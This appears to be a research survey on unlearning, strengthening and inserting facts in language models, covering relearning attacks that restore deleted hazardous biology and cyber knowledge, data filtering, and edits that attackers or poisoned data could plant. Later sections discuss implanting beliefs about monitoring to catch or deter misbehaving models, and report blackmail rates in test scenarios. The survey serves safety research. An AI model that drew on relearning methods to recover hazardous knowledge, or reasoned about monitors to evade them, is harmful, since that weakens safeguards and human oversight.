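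These deletions also spread too little. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new, differently worded questions about the same topics. A model could lose harmless knowledge of neighbouring biology and still answer a reworded question about the hazardous topic. This result, from methods that aim to remove knowledge rather than redirect it, supports *KnowledgeSmith*'s finding that unlearning spreads too little. But it doesn't support the idea that unlearning therefore does little damage to other knowledge and abilities.

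The damage also depends on what the developer deletes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that standard methods work well on TOFU's invented authors, who have little connection to the model's other knowledge, but harm related expertise when the target is hazardous science. Results from TOFU may therefore make deletion look more precise than it is.

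### Finding the damage before users do

A developer can't test every fact that a deletion might affect, so *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the damage inside the model. It trains a cross-coder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one shared set of features to describe the activations of both the original and the unlearned model. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vector is much shorter in the unlearned model, unlearning has suppressed that feature.

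Researchers applied a cross-coder to three models after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. A language model described each affected feature and assigned it to a subject, and the researchers compared these subjects with those in which MMLU scores had fallen. The match was 92–98%, compared with 47% for random choices. The cross-coder needed only general text, not the unlearning data. But it needs the unlearned model, so it identifies damage that has already happened.

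*PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict the damage from a deletion before it is made, using features of the material to be deleted, the material used for testing and the relationship between them. It separates the intended loss from damage within the same domain and damage in unrelated domains. An average score over general knowledge would hide these differences.

### What strengthening does to other facts

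Researchers don't seem to have directly measured the side effects of strengthening knowledge. That would require training a model only on facts it already knows, then testing it on what those facts imply, on neighbouring facts and on general ability. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model trained to link terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, to their identifiers. Before training, the model gave the right identifier for 43 terms. During training, it began to get 24 of these wrong, but more slowly if they were in the training set, so training on a known fact seems to help preserve it. The losses are weak evidence about strengthening, because the model was also learning new terms, which could have displaced the old ones.

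Strengthening a fact may even help its neighbours. A small step that strengthens "Paris" for France should also strengthen "Madrid" for Spain, about as much as a deletion step would weaken it, because the two gradients are opposite. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' results with half-known facts. The same overlap could also make "Paris" more likely as an answer about other countries, but nobody appears to have checked how often that happens. Park and Cho's over-strengthened image classifiers lost general accuracy, though this may not carry over to facts in a language model.

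In the table below, "empty" marks a combination for which no direct measurement seems to exist. The insertion row mostly covers replacements.

| Operation | Consequences, which should change | Neighbours, which should not | General ability, which should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Often missed: Rinberg and colleagues found much smaller drops on reworded questions about the same topic | Damaged most when close to the target, with all eight methods tested | Depends on the method: lasting drops with gradient difference and TAR, smooth recovery with distance for ELM |
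| Strengthening | Empty | Indirect evidence only: practising half-known facts helped others in Gekhman and colleagues' study | Empty for facts in language models |
| Insertion | Mostly missed by weight edits, better covered by synthetic document finetuning | Other facts about the subject suffer, and Sun and colleagues found that surprising texts prime unrelated answers | From no measurable loss to guessing, depending on model size, in *KnowledgeSmith*'s AlphaEdit runs |

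## How well each change survives further training

After deleting, strengthening or inserting a fact, a developer may train the model for another purpose, and anyone else can do the same if the weights are public. A deletion fails if this training brings the old answer back, while strengthening and insertion fail if it weakens the answer the developer wanted. Researchers have tested deletions this way much more often than the other two operations, partly because further training also helps show whether a deletion removed a fact or only hid it.

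### The relearning test and its baseline

In the simplest relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model on the deleted fact itself and count the steps until it gives the right answer again. Any model can learn that Paris is the capital of France, so the count is informative only when compared with that of a model that never learned the fact and gets the same training. If the unlearned model needs 5 steps and the other model needs 100, the deletion left something behind that let the model relearn the fact in 95 fewer steps. If both need 100, this test gives no evidence that any trace of the fact remained.

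A stricter version trains the model on some of the deleted facts and tests it on the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* takes this design from a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, and cites recovery rates above 88% from that study. If the two sets of facts are independent, training on one doesn't reveal the answers to questions about the other, so a model that never learned those answers could only guess. Any improvement over guessing must then come from knowledge the model kept after unlearning.

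The baseline matters because two models can give nearly the same outputs and still learn the deleted knowledge at very different speeds. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English text alone. To delete Korean from the first model, they trained it to copy the second model's output probabilities in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the English-only model did.

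They then had a randomly initialised network copy the same outputs. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the first copy's advantage must have come from its old weights. They found the same pattern when they deleted multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Languages and arithmetic are much broader than single facts, but the experiment shows that a model can match the outputs of one that never learned something and still relearn it faster.

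Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found a similar difference inside a small transformer that had memorised nine short texts. They trained it to imitate a model that had never memorised those texts. Its lowest probability for a memorised continuation fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, with almost no change in perplexity. But at one layer, a probe could still separate memorised texts from control texts with 92% accuracy, compared with 59% in the model that the transformer imitated.

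### How much comes back

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same limited amount of relearning and measured how much accuracy each regained on hazardous questions about biology and computer security. The version unlearned with RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, regained 27.4 percentage points, and the one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2.

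They also measured what each method had changed inside the model. For a given set of texts, they calculated how strongly the loss responds to each weight, using the squared gradient, and compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning. They did this for the hazardous material and for general text from Wikipedia. Together with the relearning results, the measurements divide the methods into three groups:

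| What unlearning changed | Methods | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mostly sensitivities on the hazardous material | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Sensitivities on general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

Low recovery is therefore ambiguous. The models in the first group had lost hardly any knowledge, so they had little to regain. Unlearning had damaged the models in the last group so badly that a short round of training couldn't repair them. A relearning score is informative only for a model that has stopped answering the targeted questions and can still answer others.

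Across the 11 models, those with larger internal changes on the hazardous material tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65), so a larger change does not make a deletion more durable. Ataee and Triantafillou do not subtract what a model that never had the knowledge would gain from the same training, so some of the 27-point gain may be new learning.

Rupa and Andy tested whether the location of a deletion affects how quickly it gives way. They used a four-layer transformer that had memorised a secret, edited different parts of it, and then trained it on the secret until the probability of the right continuation exceeded 0.9:

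| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| Value matrix in attention | 1 |
| Embedding | 2 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP | 3 |
| Nothing | 2 |

The last row is a reason not to read much into the differences. The unedited model already gave the secret with near certainty but still took two steps to meet the criterion, so a gap of one or two steps is probably noise from the start of training. The comparison also lacks a model that never learned the secret. Still, it shows that none of the edits offered real protection against training on the secret itself.

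By contrast, when the edited model was trained on background text that never mentioned the secret, its probability for the secret stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps, lower than the 0.016 limit for a randomly initialised network. Whether a deletion lasts evidently depends on what the later training contains.

### Similar sentences restore more than similar topics

Further training on harmless text can bring back deleted knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences matters more than whether the text shares a topic with that knowledge.

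Researchers made a Llama 2 chat model forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and tested whether it could still give their full names. One test question asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then trained the model further on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test questions.

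To check that the sets differed in form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sentence)

Name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for other questions about the authors whose names had been deleted. Training on the name questions restored more of the deleted names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, a few updates on the name questions brought deleted names back, while training on the other questions restored none.

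Surprisingly, only the set that failed contains the deleted names. A model that had never learned "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" could hardly have produced that name after training on the set that worked. Unlearning had apparently blocked a general way of answering such questions, and training on other authors unblocked it.

The effect is also the reverse of a side effect of deletion. Sondej and Yang's measurements suggest that unlearning "Paris" partly unlearns "Madrid". If so, training on "Madrid" should partly restore "Paris". Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that sentences of similar form produce gradients close to those of the deleted material.

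An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR, concluded that the topic of the later training text was the main factor in how much deleted knowledge returned. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's training sets differed in size, so a fixed number of passes through the data gave the larger sets more updates. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, related text lost most of its advantage over unrelated text. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

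One suggestion is to rewrite the material in many different forms before unlearning it, so that the deletion doesn't depend on one kind of sentence. This reduced recovery of the deleted knowledge and made unlearning faster and less harmful to the model's other abilities.

### Predicting which deletions will fail

If blocked knowledge stays close to the output, it may be possible to predict recovery without relearning. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this on models unlearned on TOFU. They used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that allows for the average effect of later layers. For questions that the model no longer answered with the author's name, they counted how often part of the name was still among the lens's top ten words in the middle-to-late layers. They then scaled this rate, A:

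accessibility = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

A score of zero matches a model that was never trained on the authors, and one matches the model before unlearning. The median over 398 unlearned models was 0.69.

They then selected some of these models, trained each on some of the deleted authors and tested it on the rest. They gave the never-trained model the same training and subtracted its gains. Models with higher accessibility recovered more facts (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer steps (−0.70). Among models that passed a standard test of forgetting, where a warning would be most useful, the correlation between accessibility and the amount recovered was only 0.18.

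Accessibility barely predicted which facts would return, scoring between 0.50 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability of the answer before relearning was only a slightly better predictor, at 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a retrieval route that many facts share, so relearning a few facts restores it for the rest. That would also explain why practising the right kind of question was enough in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

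Accessibility also stopped being a good guide once the researchers trained models to lower it. They compared it with the depth score from activation patching, which measures how much of a fact has gone from the residual stream:

| Unlearned model | Accessibility | Depth | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
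| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Trained without an accessibility penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Trained with a strong accessibility penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The penalty lowered accessibility, but depth hardly changed and more facts came back. The model still stored the names but had learned to do so in a way the lens did not detect.

The first four rows also show that the same method can produce durable or fragile deletions, depending on its settings. The results table has no measure of general ability for RMU, so its 0% could come from a damaged model. That is less likely for gradient difference, since the deep version scored higher on general ability than the shallow one (0.56 against 0.44). Depth seems to predict durability better than the choice of method does, but this is based on only a handful of models.

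### Choosing where to delete

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing doesn't help to choose the layer where an edit will succeed. But the location of an edit does seem to affect whether it lasts through further training.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited two Gemma models and one Llama model to change which sport the models associated with various athletes. They compared two ways of choosing the weights to train. The first, causal tracing, selects components by their effect on the final answer. The second selects the layers that first add the athlete's sport to the residual stream. They found these "fact lookup" layers by training a probe for the sport at every layer and noting where its accuracy rose quickly.

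In one experiment, researchers edited a model's knowledge of which sports 16 or 64 athletes play, then retrained it on the true sports of half of them and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers returned when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the fact-lookup layers.

Probe results suggest why some edits survived retraining better than others. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Those edits had mostly changed the later components that extract the answer and put it into words, so retraining only had to repair those components. Edits to the fact-lookup layers changed what the model wrote into the residual stream. They also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, which require a different way of extracting the answer.

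MLP layers aren't the only place to intervene. Before any layer runs, the model converts each token into a vector called its embedding, and the embedding of "Hogwarts" may already carry a link to Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, developed a method called EMBER to remove such links. It rewrites the embeddings as combinations of shared directions, each used by only a small set of tokens, and picks out the directions that belong to the unwanted concept. For each affected token t, the new embedding is

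e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Each z is an unwanted direction, each y is the amount of that direction in this token, and δ sets the strength. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, EMBER changed at most 174 token embeddings per concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

The researchers deleted 18 concepts, trained the models on a few paragraphs about each, and then tested them with four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. In the Llama model, accuracy after this training was 70% with RMU alone and 47% with EMBER added. For CRISP, a method that suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder, adding EMBER lowered accuracy from 76% to 52%. In a smaller Gemma model, adding EMBER lowered accuracy from 56% to 47% with RMU and from 55% to 42% with CRISP.

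The best result came from combining EMBER with a method that edits MLP weights directly instead of fine-tuning them. The Llama model's accuracy was 29% after deletion and rose only to 35% after relearning. But its accuracy on related topics fell from 92% to 76%, and some of its answers became incoherent when a prompt used a word closely tied to the deleted concept, such as "romantic" for Valentine's Day. The test also didn't include a model that had never learned the concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the regained accuracy came from reading the new paragraphs.

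### Directions that relearning doesn't easily reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks at directions within the activations instead of layers. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the high-variance directions, which are the ones that unlearning mostly affects. A simplified analysis in the paper predicts this. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been reversed along a direction with variance σ² is roughly

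recovery = 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along another direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%.

The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the others. The researchers combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes each MLP's output orthogonal to its original output. They also used CIR, the method by Sondej and Yang that removes common directions from the weight updates. The table gives accuracy before and after relearning, for held-out questions about computer security, biology and the years of historical events:

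| Method | Security (57.6% originally) | Biology (64.0% originally) | Years (68.4% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

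MCU alone barely helps RMU on the hazardous topics. For MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR, and adding MCU removes much of the remaining recovery. With both, the model scores within about seven points of random guessing on all three sets, and its MMLU score stays within 1.5 points of the original.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy on the security questions after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. So the benefit depends on which directions the method avoids.

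### Moving the model into new weights

All these methods keep most of the old weights. The experiments with copied outputs suggest a more thorough remedy: unlearn first, then train a fresh network to imitate the result. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that this slowed relearning for three unlearning methods, in some cases almost to the speed of a model trained without the unwanted material. It worked less well when the unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the operations it should keep, compared with 80% for the best method, and the fresh network was also less resistant to relearning.

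Training a whole network again is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing them with random noise N, and then repairs the model by training it to imitate its undamaged self:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1, the network starts from scratch. A larger α made the deletion last longer but required more repair. An α of 0.2 had a noticeable effect for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

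UNDO's advantage was smaller on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by about 5% on average, and some other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

### Inserted facts

The sports edits are also evidence of how long insertions last, because Guo and colleagues gave each athlete a new, false sport. If the model relearns an athlete's original sport, the insertion has failed. Guessing among the three sports in the data would be right about a third of the time, so a recovery of 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers suggests that most of the inserted answers were still in place.

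Two of their other experiments show how much this depends on the relationship between facts. In one, they changed the sport of every player of a given sport, such as basketball, to golf. Retraining on half the players then corrected the rest, since the model only had to learn that these "golfers" play basketball. In the other, they replaced unrelated facts from a standard editing dataset, and retraining on half of the true answers restored almost none of the others. Both results held whichever weights they had edited. An inserted fact may thus be fairly safe when unrelated facts are corrected, but not when the corrections follow a pattern that also applies to it.

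Some evidence also comes from training that doesn't aim to correct anything. In *KnowledgeSmith*'s runs of successive changes, the first changed fact survived the later changes far better with AlphaEdit than with ReLearn, so durability depends on how the developer inserts a fact. Newly learned facts can also fade as a model learns more. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a second set of biographies, its knowledge of the first set faded.

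If further training disturbs the weights that a replacement relies on, it might also bring back the old answer by accident, as Holmov and colleagues did deliberately with a mask. Training on the capitals of other countries could restore "Paris", as training on names restored answers after unlearning, although that experiment involved no inserted facts.

Slocum and colleagues tested claims inserted with synthetic documents and found that models kept most of them when challenged in conversation. This is limited evidence that the claims would survive further training, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The claims could still fade when the developer trains the model on something else.

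### Strengthened facts

A strengthened fact should last longer because it starts with a larger lead. In the three-city example, strengthening raises the score of "Paris" from 2 to 4, with "Lyon" and "Rome" at 0. Suppose later training changes these scores directly, following the gradient in small steps, to make "Lyon" the answer. The ordinary fact loses its lead after about 1.5 units of training and the strengthened one after about 2.5. Doubling the lead makes the fact last only about 1.7 times as long, because training pushes "Paris" down harder while its probability is high.

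This calculation treats strengthening only as a higher score. The fact might survive damage to its original route if strengthening also adds a second route to the answer. If strengthening only makes the fact easier to access, the same damage could affect strengthened and ordinary facts alike. Testing durability could therefore help distinguish kinds of strengthening that produce the same output.

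The experimental evidence is thin. The gene-term study in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* and the replay experiment by Ou and colleagues both suggest that practice protects known facts, but both continued the practice during the later training. Neither shows whether a fact strengthened beforehand and then left alone lasts longer than one that was never strengthened.

### When the model learned the fact

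Much of the research on durable deletion uses TOFU, whose facts the models learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Facts from pretraining may be harder to remove for good. In the table of MCU results, which covers pretrained knowledge, relearning restored 62–90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. On TOFU, some of the models that Song and colleagues tested regained only 2–3% of the deleted facts and kept most of their general ability. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different training and measures of recovery, and most of the facts returned in some other TOFU models.

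Ataee and Triantafillou found that most unlearning methods left the models' sensitivities almost untouched on TOFU and a set of news articles, while the same methods often changed them a good deal on hazardous science. One explanation is that a recent, shallow addition takes little change to undo, whereas a model's knowledge of biology is spread widely. But a near-zero change can also mean that the method failed, so the models' outputs need to be checked as well.

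Rupa and Andy found that text memorised in pretraining and text memorised in fine-tuning also look different inside a model. They trained a probe to recognise texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, such as software licences, then fine-tuned the model until it had memorised a new string. The probe classified the new string at or very near chance at every layer, so the string lacked the internal signature the probe had learned from the older texts. The experiment used one very small model and didn't test how well either kind of memory resists deletion. It is still a reason to be careful about applying results from TOFU to what a model learned in pretraining.

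A clean test would teach the same invented facts to one model throughout pretraining and to another by fine-tuning at the end. The researchers would have to match how often each model saw the facts and how well it recalled them before deletion. Otherwise, a fact from pretraining might last longer only because the model had seen it thousands of times, which would be an effect of strengthening rather than timing.

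### The missing comparison

There seems to be no experiment that deletes, strengthens and inserts the same facts in one model and then gives all three versions the same further training. Comparing separate studies can't replace such an experiment, because their tests can be quite different. For example, one might show that a deletion lasts through 50 steps of training on background text, and another that an insertion survives the correction of half a dataset.

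Hase and colleagues have already run all three operations on the same facts in GPT-J, using the same methods and layers. A researcher could continue training each edited model on ordinary text, on sentences of the same form about other subjects, and on the original facts, while recording the probability of the target answer. Training the unedited model in the same way would show how much an ordinary fact fades. A model without these facts would require new pretraining, so it might be better to start with invented facts in a smaller model. If deletion and strengthening are the same operation in opposite directions, a strengthened fact should drift back towards its original probability about as fast as a deleted one. If deletion mostly blocks a route that the facts share, the deleted facts should return together as soon as training reopens it, while the strengthened ones fade separately.

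## What the differences mean for safety interventions

Safety researchers may want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model that anyone can download, overwrite that knowledge with something harmless, give a model beliefs that make it behave better, or undo a false claim that an attacker has planted. A method or test that works for one of these aims can be useless for another.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open weights

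Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. A deletion therefore has to withstand relearning, and most deletions after pretraining don't. The main alternative is to filter the training data, so that the model never stores the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, about 8–9% of all documents. A milder version kept some of these documents in the last stage of training if a small classifier judged them harmless. On biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models 34–35%. Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, with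 no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas a few hundred steps were enough to undo earlier safeguards. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that redirects a model's activations on harmful text, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. This would be expected if the filtered models never stored the knowledge, because harmless training then couldn't restore access to it.

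It is hard to put a single number on this resistance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept biology out of a small model trained on Wikipedia, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, kept medicine out of models with up to a billion parameters. Both teams then trained their models on the missing subject until they predicted text about it as well as an unfiltered model did. This took the following number of tokens:

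| Study | RMU after pretraining | Filtering alone | Most resistant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million (strict filtering or removable weights) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 0.15 million, on top of filtering | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression during pretraining) |

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The studies differ in their models, texts and training, so the rows aren't comparable. Predicting medical papers may also depend partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up without learning many facts.

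The suppression method in the table takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a model when applied after pretraining, but here the ordinary steps probably repair most of the damage as it occurs. The billion-parameter model trained this way predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model trained with filtering alone. The method's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at a billion. The timing of an update may therefore matter as much as the update rule.

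Filtering whole documents from training data discards useful text and misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained with token filtering could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

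Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and such a passage together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends filtering as one layer of defence among several. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

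### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter needs accurate labels, and a model can learn from whatever the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative that confines the updates from chosen training data to a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only these weights. On text labelled as harmless, the model ran with them switched off, so it learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could update all of the model's weights.

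One experiment measured how much Spanish leaks into the other weights when a model is trained on English and Spanish stories and its Spanish is then removed. Without its reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, even though 144 million Spanish tokens in its training data were unlabelled. The unlabelled text had mostly updated the weights that already handled Spanish. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method reduced computing efficiency by about 5%, and the largest model had only 254 million parameters.

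*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 5 billion parameters and gave each sensitive subject its own module. After one training run, a developer can switch off virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics separately. The results were close to those of filtered models, which need a new training run for each combination of subjects. When half of the training data lacked labels, the modular model did better than filtering. With the modules off, it predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Much of that 60% is probably general language ability, which helps with any text.

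Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply a similar method to pretrained models. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Their method copies the experts that are more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. Training on hazardous text then updates only the copies, which inserts the hazardous knowledge into new weights that can later be deleted. Training on ordinary text updates only the original experts, whose hazardous knowledge fades. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and cleans up the rest with a light round of RMU.

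This procedure cut a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 42.8%, whereas a model unlearned with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the method keeps the copied experts attached during this fine-tuning and removes them afterwards. The copies may absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the original experts, so the result may not hold for an outsider who trains the released model without the copies.

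### Deleting by overwriting

A developer can also replace a dangerous fact with a refusal or a falsehood. The aim is still to delete the fact, so the edit succeeds only if the old answer is gone, not just outweighed by a new one.

*Editing as Unlearning* compares editing and unlearning methods on 40 real-world facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining. The editing methods include WISE, which keeps its changes in a separate side memory. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, and the average before any change was 0.82:

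| Method | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO (unlearning) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ROME and gradient ascent also destroyed the model's other answers. Joining five questions into one edit largely solved this problem for ROME. In a test with 80 facts, this change raised ROME's combined score for forgetting and retention to 1.62 out of 2, slightly above the 1.60 for gradient difference.

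AlphaEdit had the best balance in Llama 2, but the ranking depends on the model and the facts. In Mistral 7B, the published combined score was 1.52 for gradient difference and 1.40 for AlphaEdit. On invented contracts that Llama 2 had learned through fine-tuning, AlphaEdit also erased most of what the model should have kept.

The wording of an answer can matter as well. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago", and the model trained with gradient difference named Jane Austen while describing her birth. Answers were clearer when the editing targets were tailored refusals that the model had written itself.

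All of these scores measure outputs. ROME's replacements leave most of the old fact in place, so an edited model that refuses to name Austen may still store her name. Someone with the weights could probably also bypass WISE's side memory. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for a hosted chatbot than for an open-weight model.

O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models falsehoods instead of refusals. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's 24,453 biology documents in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other with radical changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last stage of training. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but otherwise didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology.

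The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess, and that rewriting each document separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has worked when thousands of documents support one consistent claim. To replace a whole field of dangerous knowledge, it would need a consistent false version of thousands of facts, which is much harder than leaving the true documents out.

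### Implanting beliefs for safety

Some safety uses require a real insertion. A developer could implant the belief that nobody monitors a certain server, then watch whether the model misuses that server. A developer could also make a model believe that monitoring is stricter than it is, to deter bad behaviour. In both cases, the model has to act on the belief without a reminder. Stating the belief when asked isn't enough, since the model could do that and still plan as if the belief were false.

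SDF works best for claims the model already finds plausible. It suits claims about monitoring, which a model may have little means of checking. It is less suited to false scientific claims, because they conflict with much of what the model knows and a model with a search tool could look up the truth.

Anthropic uses SDF on its Claude models to encourage good behavior, not to implant falsehoods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of such documents reduced the rate of blackmail in test scenarios from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chats did. The researchers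 suggest that a model trained on chats may learn that the assistant makes things up about the topic, rather than that the information is true.

Implanting a false belief in a model raises an honesty problem that training it on a constitution or open fiction avoids. Later models may read about the practice in their training data and doubt their developer even when it tells the truth, for example when it says that a situation is not a test. Deceiving models might also wrong them, if they have interests. A deployed model could repeat the falsehood to its users. Developers can protect users by implanting false beliefs only in test copies, but models might still lose trust in their developer. Whether the safety benefit justifies that risk depends partly on how often developers will need models to believe them.

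### Finding and undoing malicious insertions

An attacker could edit a public model and upload it again under a similar name. A defender who has the original can find the change by comparing the weights and undo it by restoring the original. With ROME, the difference should be a rank-one matrix in a single layer. The defender could multiply a row of this matrix by C, the matrix of common key directions, to recover the direction of the edited subject's key, then look for names that produce a similar key.

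Insertion through poisoned training data is harder to undo, because there may be no clean copy of the model to restore. Shilov and colleagues cite research finding that the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a larger training set is not much protection.

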